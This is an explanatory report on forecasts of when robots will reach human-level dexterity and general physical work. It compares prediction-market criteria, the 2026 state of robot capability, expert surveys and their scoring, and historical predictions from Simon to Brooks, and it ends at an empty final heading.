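# Forecasts of when robots will match human dexterity and do general physical work

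## What a forecast of human-level robot work has to specify

Robots have worked in factories for decades, mostly at jobs that never change. An arm programmed to weld one joint on a car frame repeats that weld thousands of times. General physical work, by contrast, covers the range of manual tasks that an ordinary worker or householder does, in places that nobody has arranged for a robot. Researchers, company heads and amateur forecasters have predicted when machines will do such work as well as people do. Their dates are decades apart, partly because they disagree about progress and partly because they are predicting different events.

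Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, publishes a median date for many of its questions, by which the crowd thinks there is a 50% chance the event will have happened. In autumn 2025 the median was August 2032 for "a reliable and general household robot" and July 2041 for Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024), which is about a robot that can change an infant's nappy. Both dates can be right because each question has its own resolution criteria, the written conditions for deciding whether the event has happened. A robot could meet one set of criteria and fall far short of the other.

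A few terms recur in such criteria. Dexterity, or manipulation, is skill in grasping, moving, joining and using objects with hands or grippers; walking and driving are separate abilities. Transfer means performing a task with objects or in places that were not part of the robot's training. A robot is autonomous if nobody is steering it remotely (teleoperation) or has scripted its movements for that one task. Failing the autonomy condition alone can disqualify a product. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, the creator of the question *Which Company will be the first to sell 100.000 humanoid robots* ruled in October 2025 that 1X's home robot NEO did not count because people mostly operate it by remote control.

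### Four claims that often share one date

"Robots will do housework by 2030" could mean that one robot will do it once, that robots will do it reliably, that households will be able to afford one, or that most households will have one.

A single demonstration is the easiest of these to satisfy. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a "Coffee Test" in which a robot enters an unfamiliar house, finds the kitchen and makes a cup of coffee. In May 2026, the 22 traders in a Manifold market on the test put the chance that a robot would pass it before 2029 at 73%.

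Reliability is a success rate, and measuring it takes many trials. A video of one success doesn't show whether a robot works half the time or nearly always. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than one time in twenty, an evaluator has to see it succeed 59 times in a row. For less than one failure in a hundred, it takes 299 successes in a row.

A forecast also has to separate sale from ability, since a company can sell a robot that does little. In July 2026, the 112 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* gave a 74% chance that a robot costing under $20,000 and able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale by then, up from 45% the previous October. Several humanoids already sell for less than that, so the doubt is mostly about the learning. In late 2025, 161 forecasters on another Metaculus question gave a median sale date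 of May 2029 for Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, with a range from July 2027 to June 2033. That question has no deadline and appears on the page of *Will Tesla Bots be available to US consumers* (2024), which asks about sales by the end of 2030.

Wide use can lag a working product by years. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a writer recalls seeing Starship's pavement delivery robots at George Mason University and thinking they were about to be everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a great deal, but the robots were still not everywhere. The writer suspected that repair, maintenance labour and thin margins had held them back, since the hardware had worked from the start. Forecasters seem to allow for this lag. In June 2026, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which gathers figures from Metaculus and Manifold, showed an 84% chance that robots will fold laundry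 for consumers by about January 2031, but only a 40% chance that humanoids will be commonplace in the United States by then. As of October 2025, the 23 forecasters on Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected 3.47 million sales for domestic work before 2031, which would be a large industry but would leave nearly every home in the world without a humanoid.

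### What robots could do in 2026

The most careful public inventory is *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It grades autonomous robots on fourteen concrete tasks, taking the best robot for each task whatever its shape, and looks at reliability, speed, cost and transfer. Eleven of the tasks involve handling objects. Their status as of February 2026 was as follows.

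| Grade | Meaning | Handling tasks at that grade |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Fragments only; core abilities unproven even in controlled settings | Cooking simple meals; assembling IKEA furniture |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting keys and other small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
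| Validated in lab | Most abilities shown in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability | Sorting parcels on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Real use, limited in place or scope | None |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Picking and placing warehouse items |

Warehouse picking reached the top grade because operators can adapt the building to the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that works in a zone without people, picks items as different as books and bags of Skittles from storage pods at close to human speed, and calls a person when it can't handle something. Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain put reliability in such warehouses above 99%.

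Robots are less advanced at tidying bedrooms, but there is better evidence that this skill transfers to new settings. The start-up Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 model on data from about 104 homes, and its robots then put away clothes and made beds in other homes, though they often needed more than one attempt. π0.5 is a robot foundation model, which learns from broad data on many tasks before its developers adapt it to particular ones. Every leading company working on the hardest tasks in the inventory now builds on such models.

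The gaps at the bottom of the table are basic. The best furniture-assembling robot positions one type of plank while a person drives all the screws. Robot arms have grilled meat for professional chefs, but people peeled and cut the ingredients first, and no general-purpose robot had made a bowl of pasta or a salad.

These grades can go out of date quickly. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the creator of a "robot Olympics" of household challenges said that tasks such as turning a key had seemed to need a sense of force. Physical Intelligence did them with cameras alone, after people had steered the robot through each task many times to produce training data. That met the demonstration standard within months, but success across the company's Olympic tasks averaged around 52%, according to Rivière and Denain.

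News since February supports the same conclusion. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) reported in July that the start-up Sunday had reached 99.1% success at folding clothes in unfamiliar homes and planned to place its robot with families that autumn. That would move laundry towards the pilot grade. Sunday's model was also learning to vacuum, fasten zips and prepare coffee, the closest it came to cooking. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026), however, cited Stanford's AI Index as finding that robots still fail about 88% of household tasks. Sunday's percentage is for one chore practised at length, while the AI Index figure covers the range of chores in a home.

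1X planned to deliver NEO to American homes at the end of 2026, for $20,000 or $499 a month. Mielnik (2026) explained in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that the robot will not be fully autonomous at first and that remote operators will steer it. Its new hands have touch sensors and force control, but Vargas (2026) judged in *Home robots can already walk* that it still lacks the reliable autonomy needed for everyday chores. NEO is therefore being sold at a more or less affordable price without being able to perform reliably.

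Factory humanoids are in a similar position. Agility Robotics, a maker of humanoids for warehouses and factories, listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) found that the company had $174,362 of revenue and no robot sales in the first half of the year. It also found one deployment that a customer had confirmed. A related company has ordered 1,000 robots for $300 million, due to ship in 2027. The founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot estimated that buyers across the industry installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 and that only the low thousands do any work. Most of the others are for entertainment.

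### The forecasting questions and their conditions

Metaculus's August 2032 median for a household robot came from 53 forecasters. The 25th to 75th percentiles of the forecast run from April 2029 to June 2038, so the crowd gives even odds that the true date falls outside that range. Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* gives the fullest conditions for such a robot. It has almost the same title as the Metaculus question and a deadline of 1 January 2030, but Metaculus's conditions may differ in detail.

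To meet Manifold's criteria, a robot has to get around varied homes, including stairs and pets, and do at least five complete chores from a list of six kinds: cleaning, laundry, dishes, cooking, plant care and pet care. It has to do them as well as most people, in no more than five times the average human time. At most 5% of attempts may fail, and any error that a person would have to fix counts as a failure. Independent reviews or case studies from real homes have to document that the robot meets these requirements. If each kind counts as one chore, the robot can skip only one of the six. A robot that cannot cook must then do all the others, including pet care and plant care, and Rivière and Denain graded even watering as "significant limits in lab".

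Manifold's traders lost confidence during 2025. They put the chance of success before 2030 at 67% in January, 52% in July, 53% in November and 49% in December, by which time 640 traders had taken part. New videos from robot companies did not reverse the decline. One trader objected that a company can arrange the room, tune the model to it and film several takes, so a good video does not show that a robot is reliable. The market only partly supports the Metaculus forecast. A 49% chance before 2030 implies a median of about the start of that year, but interpolating between the Metaculus quartiles gives only about a 30% chance by then. The two medians were more than two years apart, even though the questions had nearly the same title.

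Metaculus' *When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction?* uses a child of about five as its standard. In December 2024 its 214 forecasters had a median of September 2026 and a range from June 2024 to March 2030. By autumn 2025, with 219 forecasters, the median had slipped six months to March 2027, and the range was April 2025 to January 2030. Manifold's *When will a humanoid robot be able* requires a humanoid to unbox a new set of more than 5,000 pieces, read the manual and finish the model in one continuous attempt. In March 2026 its expected date was June 2034, about seven years after the Metaculus median. The harder task has the later date, as the wording would suggest, but the difference is weak evidence because only four people had traded on the Manifold question.

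Another Metaculus question is whether a robot will be able to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen before 2030. Manifold's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* reproduces the conditions. The robot has to prepare at least twenty non-trivial dishes from an ordinary cookbook, in at least three kitchens that were not part of its training, with at most a week to learn where things are. It must take no more than 130% of a professional cook's time and spoil no more than 1% of dishes.

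That last figure is hard to meet because errors accumulate over a recipe. Suppose a dish takes twenty handling steps and the robot cannot recover from a mistake. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the dish succeeds 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of the time. To reach 99% for the dish, each step has to succeed about 99.95% of the time. The twelve traders on Manifold's copy of the question put the probability at 24% in September 2025, down from 28% in May.

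Metaculus' most popular question on robot dexterity is *When will the first general AI system be devised*. In early December 2026, its median forecast was 15 April 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters. According to Manifold's question of the same name, which copies the criteria, one system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, score highly on an academic question set, solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt, and assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from human-readable instructions.

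All four conditions have to hold, so the chance of meeting them by any date cannot exceed the chance of passing the car test by that date. The crowd's median of April 2030 therefore implies at least a 50% chance of passing the car test by then. *Forecasting AGI*, a February 2025 comparison of such questions, concluded that robotic skill was probably the limiting condition and that a system able to do all purely intellectual work might exist before this question resolves. Forecasts on a companion question support that conclusion. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) set tests that a machine can take entirely on a screen. In October 2025 the median forecast for that question was October 2027, compared with June 2033 for the question that includes the car test. The other tests also differ between the two questions, so the whole gap of nearly six years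 can't be attributed to the car test.

The car condition is also looser than it looks. A single assembly is enough, with no required failure rate or price, and a "sufficiently similar" demonstration also counts. Even a confident, credible statement from the developers that their system could meet the criteria can settle the question. The question is stricter in requiring a unified system, so a laundry-folding model combined with a chatbot would not qualify. General models are making some progress with robots. Clark described a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, got a four-legged robot through all but one of a set of tasks in under ten minutes, while people helped by an earlier model had needed 181 minutes. It failed to return a ball to its starting position.

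### Where the nine years could come from

The median forecasts for the household robot and the nappy-changing robot are almost nine years apart, so comparing them is a good test of how much wording matters. The table uses Manifold's conditions for the household robot and the title of the Metaculus question for the nappy-changing robot.

| Condition | Household robot (Manifold) | Nappy-changing robot (Metaculus) | Which robot it delays |
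|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Exists anywhere in the world | On sale to the general public | Nappy |
| Tasks | At least five kinds of chore | One | Household |
| What it handles | Mostly household objects | A live infant | Nappy |
| Failures | At most 5% of attempts | "Reliably and safely", no figure | Nappy, probably |
| Time | Up to five times the human average | No limit in the title | Household |
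| Human help | Instructions allowed, rescue counts as failure | "Unassisted" | Neither, much |

Judging by breadth and speed alone, the nappy robot should arrive first, so the remaining conditions together have to explain more than nine years of delay. The requirement that the robot be on sale probably doesn't explain this by itself, because the same website's users expected Tesla to be selling humanoids to consumers by 2029. The likelier cause is that a company has to sell the public a machine for use on a baby. A household robot can put one plate in twenty in the wrong place and still pass, but no parent would accept that error rate in a robot changing their child, and a manufacturer would want far stronger evidence of safety before selling one. If so, a laboratory could demonstrate a competent nappy change on a doll in the early 2030s, and the forecasting question would still stay open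 for years.

Some of the gap may be noise. In December 2024, Metaculus's range for the nappy robot ran from May 2033 to December 2060, with a 5% chance of arrival after 2100. That range overlaps the household robot's by five years.

### Small crowds and distant dates

The July 2041 median comes from eighteen forecasters. If they were a random sample from a larger pool and each had named a single date, the pool's true median could plausibly lie anywhere from the fifth-earliest date to the fourteenth, about the middle half of the list. Between December 2024 and autumn 2025, the nappy question gained one forecaster and its median moved by thirteen months.

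Distant closing dates make this worse. The nappy question closes at the end of 2099, so its forecasters are unlikely to learn how they did and have little reason to revise. The Lego question may have been neglected too, since in both snapshots the 25th percentile was several months in the past, although the crowd was still forecasting a future event. A good record on other Metaculus questions is limited reassurance, because it covers only resolved questions, and a reader's comment on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* noted that Metaculus had done worse on AI than on other subjects.

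A large number of forecasters reduces sampling error but not the errors they share. Metaculus's general-AI question had 1,499 forecasters in February 2025, when the median was April 2030. The median moved to June 2033 by October and was back at April 2030 by December 2026. Most of the forecasters were reading the same news, and their forecasts moved together. The household and nappy medians date from autumn 2025, before the general-AI median moved back and before the probability of an under-$20,000 robot rose from 45% to 74%, so the current medians for both are probably somewhat earlier.

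## How the AI researcher surveys have scored so far

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each time it asked when AI would be able to fold laundry, build Lego sets and outrun the fastest people. Some of the forecast dates have passed, so some of these forecasts can already be scored, unlike the Metaculus and Manifold questions about household robots, which are still open.

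*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports 352 respondents to the first survey, held in 2016. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 to the second, and the third, in 2023, had 2,778. Response rates ranged from 15% to 21%. The first two surveys invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and the third added four more venues.

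The 2023 survey expanded from two venues to six, but none is a robotics venue, so roboticists were probably still a small minority. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for all three physical tasks, researchers from the new venues gave dates within three months of those given by researchers from the original two. This shows agreement among general AI researchers, who may know a lot about learning algorithms but little about motors and grippers.

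### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for a task. Under the fixed-probabilities framing, they give the number of years until the task has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being possible. Under the fixed-years framing, they give the chance that it will be possible within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, half of the respondents got each framing.

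AI Impacts then fits a curve to each person's three points. It uses the cumulative gamma distribution, which starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%. The curve has a shape parameter k and a scale parameter θ:

F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

The fitting procedure finds the k and θ that minimise the squared gaps between the curve and the person's three probabilities. The analysts then average everyone's curves year by year. The survey's median date is the year the averaged curve reaches 50%.

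Averaging probabilities gives a different result from averaging dates. Suppose three people are almost certain that a task will take two, five and forty years. The averaged probability is about 33% after two years and 67% after five, so the median is five years. Averaging their dates would give nearly sixteen years. Averaging probabilities therefore stops a few people who answer "never" from pushing the date back indefinitely.

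The fitted curves have two parameters, so they usually can't match all three of a respondent's answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the example of a respondent who put a 90% chance on an event within 150 years, while the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. But when Adamczewski substituted curves that match every answer exactly, the aggregate forecasts hardly changed.

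The question's framing matters far more. When Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked in 2023 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median answer was 34 years in the fixed-years group and 17 in the fixed-probabilities group. The typical respondent in the fixed-years group gave the shop assistant's job a 50% chance of being automatable by 2043, but about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group put the even-odds date in that year or earlier. The two questions are logically equivalent, so many respondents can't have had a firm date in mind. AI Impacts gives the two framings equal weight because it doesn't know which is more accurate.

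### The physical tasks and the word "feasible"

The 2016 figures below are from Grace, Salvatier and colleagues. The wiring figure is from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint on the 2023 survey.

| Task, in the survey's words | First asked | Answers | Median | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | 2016 | 30 | 5.6 years | About the start of 2022 |
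| "Physically assemble any LEGO set given the pieces and instructions", with "non-specialized robotics hardware" | 2016 | 35 | 8.4 years | Late 2024 |
| "Beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets", with "a bipedal robot body" | 2016 | 28 | 11.8 years | Spring 2028 |
| "Physically install the electrical wiring in a new home", "without more input from humans" | 2023 | About 250 | 17 years | About 2040 |

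The forecast dates are for when a task becomes feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in under a year if it chose to. Respondents were told to ignore whether any lab would choose to. If a robot does the task, it was feasible by then and perhaps up to a year earlier. If no robot has done it by the forecast date, a miss is still hard to prove, because labs may have been unable to do it or may not have tried.

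*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a 2023 exercise, counted a task as achieved only if a lab had done it and said so within a year of the forecast date. Its author conceded that this is stricter than the survey's wording. The tasks that no lab had yet done by that standard included laundry, two feats in video games, and learning Go from about as much practice as a human gets. The author guessed that top labs would have had a 40–50% chance of managing two of those four if they had spent the previous year trying.

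### Laundry and Lego came late

Surveyed researchers predicted that robots would be able to fold laundry by about the start of 2022, or by early 2023 if a lab needed the full year the survey allowed. In 2023, Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* still listed the task as not yet achieved.

The 99.1% success rate that Sunday had reached by July 2026 probably satisfies "as well", but it doesn't show whether the robot is "as fast". If a shop employee folds a shirt in 30 seconds and a robot takes a minute, the robot fails the survey's test however neat its shirts are. Shop staff also have an easier task, since they mostly fold clean garments on a flat table rather than emptying a tangled basket in a stranger's bedroom. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain graded basic laundry as "validated in lab", which is short of parity with a paid worker.

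How far off the forecast was depends on whether Sunday's robots fold quickly enough. If they do, folding became feasible by about mid-2025, since the definition allows for a year of work, and the forecast was up to three and a half years too early. If they are too slow and no large lab could have done better, the forecast is already off by nearly five years. Lack of effort is now a weak explanation, because several well-funded companies use laundry as their main demonstration.

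The researchers' forecast for a robot that could assemble any Lego set on sale was late 2024. In autumn 2025, Metaculus forecasters were still waiting for a robot to meet an easier standard, matching a five-year-old at Lego. Assembling IKEA furniture, the nearest household task in Epoch AI's inventory, had the lowest grade in February 2026. So the Lego milestone also looks late, by about two years so far. Lack of effort is a more plausible explanation here than for laundry, though, since few customers would pay for a robot that builds toys.

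### The race came early

In April 2026 a humanoid robot finished the Beijing humanoid half-marathon (21.0975 km) in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. At that average pace, it would cover 5 km in 11:57, which is faster than both Berihu Aregawi's 2021 road record of 12:49 and Joshua Cheptegei's 2020 track time of 12:35.

This is an inference from a longer race. The 11:57 is an average that leaves out the time lost to a standing start, although a robot that can hold a pace for 50 minutes can presumably hold it for 12. An event staged for robots also differs somewhat from a race against elite runners through city streets with corners and kerbs. It is unclear from the survey's wording whether the robot has to steer itself or whether a crew may service it on the way. These objections probably don't change the verdict, since the task only has to be feasible. The 2016 respondents expected it in spring 2028,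 so it came about two years early.

One early result and two late ones are too few to show a general bias. Respondents did get the order wrong: they expected laundry first and the race last, and the race came first. But this is weak evidence, because a random ordering of three tasks would put the one expected last in first place a third of the time. The record on dexterity is worse, because the early result was for running, which involves no handling of objects, and both handling tasks whose forecast dates have passed were late.

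### How the respondents did on other tasks

The 2016 respondents did better on the full list of 32 tasks, most of which a computer can do without a body. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* found that ten had been done by February 2023, compared with the nine they had expected. It gave their forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, which is the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the task was done, 0 if not). Lower is better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

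That margin is small. After readers disputed some of the verdicts, the author calculated that counting one more task, a good school history essay, would bring the score to 0.24. The author told one reader that random guessing would have scored about 0.36, given that respondents had to make 10%, 50% and 90% forecasts. Shuffling the same dates at random among the tasks gave a score of 0.31, which suggests that the respondents knew something about which tasks would come sooner.

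The 2022 respondents did much worse. Alexander found that AI achieved nine tasks earlier than they expected and none later, with eight of the nine dates falling outside their 90% confidence intervals. Their median forecast for AI playing poker well enough to win the World Series was 2027, though a program had already played that well in 2019. Many respondents were evidently not following work outside their own specialty, and most do not specialize in robotics.

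### Dates that slipped as the years passed

Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016, and 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. Alexander's figures show how the dates changed for the physical tasks. His figures are plain medians, so they aren't comparable with the blended dates in the table above.

| Task | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | Slip over six years |
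|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | Mid-2021 | 2027 | 5.5 years |
| Win the 5 km race | 2026 | 2032 | 6 years |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | 2027 | 1 year |

The forecast dates for laundry and the race moved later by nearly as many years as had passed between the surveys. Respondents put laundry about five years away in both surveys, and the race ten. Alexander suggested that respondents pick a number of years that sounds right for a task of that difficulty, and that the same number sounds right whenever they are asked. In 22 of the 32 cases on his list, the 2022 median was exactly five or ten years after the survey, which supports his suggestion because it looks more like rounding than calculation.

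Respondents in 2022 could see that no robot was folding like a shop employee, so they were right to move their forecast for that task later. Moving the forecast for the race later was a mistake, because the race was less than four years away.

The 2023 respondents partly corrected the 2022 forecast for the race, moving the date 3.5 years earlier under the fixed-probabilities framing (p = 0.04, 95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6.8 years). The estimated shifts for laundry and Lego were under a year and could easily have been zero. The shift for the race could also be luck, since Grace and colleagues ran 39 such comparisons and about two would reach that level by chance. Still, it was in the right direction, and the race was the one physical task that robots were about to achieve. The combined 2023 forecast gave all three tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2033.

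*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate 2019 survey of 524 respondents, who appeared more optimistic than those of 2016 about when robots could assemble any Lego set. If they expected it before late 2024, the 2016 forecast, they were further off. AI Impacts warned against comparing the two surveys closely because the 2019 team had reworded many of the questions.

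All of these answers are at least three years old and predate the robot foundation models that put away clothes in unfamiliar homes.

### House wiring and a Millennium Prize problem

House wiring is the survey item closest to general physical work, because an electrician has to read a plan, drill, pull cable through walls and make safe connections. The 2023 respondents expected a robot to be able to do it in 17 years, or by about 2040. They expected it to take 27 years, or until about 2050, for a machine to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems.

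In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The solution came less than three years after the survey and about 24 years earlier than forecast. Wiring a house remains far off by comparison. In February 2026, robots in the lab still had significant limits in connecting cables inside a PC.

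Respondents were too pessimistic about mathematics and running but too optimistic about laundry and Lego. The error on a mathematical task is thus a poor guide to the error on a manual one, and the scored tasks don't support bringing the wiring date forward by a similar amount. If respondents were also too optimistic about wiring, as they were about the other handling tasks, 2040 could be too early.

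### All tasks and all occupations

The most quoted dates from these surveys are about work in general. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, and the median for every occupation was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart.

Grace and colleagues suggested in the preprint that respondents may picture physical manipulation when thinking about occupations but not about tasks. If so, 2047 is mostly a forecast about mental work, and it is a mistake to use it as a date for capable robots. They also suggested that respondents may have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, and noted that respondents answered the occupations question only after considering four particular jobs, which could also explain the difference.

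One result from the same survey counts against the physical explanation. Respondents also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Computing and mathematical jobs drew the most answers (91), followed by scientific jobs (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management and the arts. The healthcare group includes surgeons and dentists, who work with their hands, but building trades, cleaning and repair were not in the top five. If worries about dexterity were behind the 2116 date, one would expect more respondents to have named those jobs.

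Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported at least one of the two dates, and six of those gave only the earlier one, for tasks. His own combined estimate, which weights the two questions equally, has a median of 2073.

Respondents to the 2016 survey also expected AI to outperform people at driving a truck by 2027, at retail work by 2031 and at surgery by 2053, according to its abstract. A table in the appendix gives very different figures for the three jobs, apparently because of swapped row labels. The later surveys put all three jobs further off. The truck forecast is nearly due, but it concerns driving. The retail forecast, for 2031, will be the first of the three to depend partly on handling objects.

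## How earlier dated predictions about robots turned out

The survey forecasts go back only to 2016, but people had been predicting dates for capable robots for half a century before that. To score one of these predictions, a reader needs its original wording and date, and must decide whether it concerns capability, production or use. Firschein (1973) separated some of these categories in a survey that asked AI experts when each imagined product would exist as a prototype and when it would be on sale.

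### Robots expected by the 1980s

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* traces the sentence to his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. *This week in The History of AI* attributes it to an earlier book, from 1960, which would move the deadline from 1985 to 1980. The prediction is about capability, and it covers manual work as well as mental work. RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) suggested that Simon may only have been wrong about the timing. That looks more plausible for mental work now than it did in 2020. No general-purpose robot had yet made a salad in February 2026, so for manual work the prediction is at least 41 years late.

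In 1963 and 1964, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer ran a Delphi study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Experts in such a study answer several rounds of questionnaires and see a summary of the group's opinions between rounds. One item was the widespread use of robots for refuse collection, as "household slaves" and as sewer inspectors. The results list the items in order of median date, and this one falls between items dated 1979 and 1990.

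The prediction was that robots would be in use, and for homes it is at least 36 years late. Utilities do send remote-controlled robots down sewers, so whether it came true depends partly on which of the three jobs is judged. The panel probably also disagreed more than its median suggests. For an event *x* years away, the middle half of answers in the study typically ran from about ⅔*x* to 1⅔*x* years. If that held here, the upper quartile would fall between 1989 and 2007, and a quarter of the experts would have named a later date. The study's description of the year 2100 also mentions household robots.

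Time's *The Futurists*, a 1966 essay about life in 2000, predicted mechanical arms that would cook and serve dinner, and robots that would wash dishes and windows, vacuum and cut the grass. As evidence, it cited an existing computer-controlled arm that could "see" a ball. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, each built for a single job, went on sale within a few years of 2000, but nobody sold the robot cook.

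*A 1975 Technology Forecast* (Baudin, 2020) reproduces the results of a Delphi study of production engineers, whose median date for fully automating and optimising complete manufacturing plants was 1985. The Japanese robot maker Fanuc has run a plant with almost no people since about 2001. The forecast was about 16 years early if one such plant is enough, but it still hasn't come true for ordinary factories.

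### Moravec's generations and Gates's undated robot

The roboticist Hans Moravec is best known for Moravec's paradox, the observation that it is easier to make machines do well on adult reasoning tests than to give them the perception and movement of a small child. In 1999 he described four generations of general-purpose robots and compared the mental powers of each to those of an animal.

One forecast was that by 2010 there would be robots as large as people, with the abilities of a lizard, that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. Specialised machines could vacuum before then, but the general-purpose robot is at least 16 years late. In February 2026, Epoch AI still rated robots' ability to take out the rubbish as having "significant limits in lab".

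Moravec predicted that the 2020 generation of robots would have the mind of a mouse and learn from experience on the job. Laboratory robots were learning by 2020, but nobody was selling a general-purpose robot that did. The robot foundation models of 2025 are closer to what he described, so on a generous reading the capability arrived about five years late, though no such robot is on sale yet. His remaining predictions are a monkey-like robot that rehearses actions in a mental model of the world by 2030, and one that reasons like a person by 2040.

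Moravec based these dates on computing power. He thought the mouse generation would need about 100,000 million instructions per second. Desktop processors passed that figure well before 2020, as he expected, but robots did not gain the skills he predicted. Other forecasts that extrapolate one input, such as computing power or training data, could fail in the same way if they assume that dexterity will keep pace.

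Bill Gates's 2007 article "A Robot in Every Home" can't be scored as a dated prediction because Gates gave no date of his own. He did repeat a South Korean ministry's hope of putting a robot in every home in that country by 2013, which was not met.

### Brooks and his "no earlier than" dates

Rodney Brooks is the best-documented sceptic. He co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and his later company Rethink Robotics sold thousands of upper-body humanoids. He has a commercial interest in the argument because his current company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment.

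In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) argued that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. He promised to score his dates every January until 2050. The comments below are his, from *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* and a mid-2026 revision, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. NET means "no earlier than".

| Robot | Date given in 2018 | January 2026 | Mid-2026 |
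|---|---|---|---|
| Dexterous hands, generally available | NET 2030, by 2040 "(I hope!)" | Suction grippers much better, jointed hands very slow to improve | Unchanged |
| Gets around almost any US home: lab demonstration | NET 2026 | None that can manage even one step | Still none |
| The same robot as a product | NET 2030 if expensive, NET 2035 if affordable | No new date | "In real danger" |
| Helps elderly people physically with several tasks | NET 2028 | Demonstrations of single tasks only | Scored as correct, 18 months early |
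| Carries a parcel from vehicle to inside the front door: lab demonstration | NET 2025 | None | No plausible one |
| The same robot in service | NET 2028 | Not expected this decade | Scored as correct, 18 months early |

Brooks concluded in January that his predictions had "held up pretty well" but that he had been slightly too optimistic overall. In the scorecard's section on what he nearly got wrong, he writes that in 2018 he almost predicted when Bitcoin's price would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew too little about the subject. That was sensible, but it means his list contains only the questions he felt sure of.

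His good score is less impressive than it looks, because "no earlier than" (NET) dates are hard to get wrong. A NET date means that an event has almost no chance of happening before then, so only an early arrival can refute it. The forecast still counts as correct if the event happens much later or never happens. Someone who wrote "NET 2500" beside every robot would have a perfect record until one of them arrived, without telling anyone anything useful. Median dates are different, because a well-calibrated forecaster should see about half of all events happen before them, so no single result proves a median wrong.

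A reader judging a NET date therefore also has to consider how soon afterwards the event happened. Brooks seems to accept this, and he evidently meant his dates as rough estimates too. A home robot that appears in 2045 would satisfy "NET 2030", yet he describes his product dates as in danger because nobody has given the laboratory demonstration that should come first. Brooks also gave some predictions both a NET and a BY date, which is a clearer test because the prediction fails if the event happens either too early or too late. The hands are the only physical robot ability in the table with both dates, and their window stays open until 2040.

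Brooks also scores his own predictions, which matters in borderline cases. In January 2026 he wrote that nobody had demonstrated the last ten yards of a delivery. His mid-2026 post links to a 2019 film in which a humanoid gets out of a van and carries a parcel up three steps to a house. Brooks calls the film "humanoid robot theater", and the robot leaves the parcel outside, so he can reasonably say it fails his criteria. A more lenient judge might say his date for the demonstration was six years too late.

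Brooks's newest prediction is even harder to score. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, from 2025, he wrote that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", but "pathetic" has no threshold. He has since added that dexterity may improve markedly in the next ten years and still deserve the word. If generally available dexterous hands would count as not pathetic, the new prediction also rules out more than half of his 2030–2040 window for them. He is even more pessimistic about humanoids that can take over people's manual jobs at lower cost. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he calls the belief that this will happen within decades "pure fantasy thinking", mainly because of how companies train the robots' hands.

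### What the optimists promised

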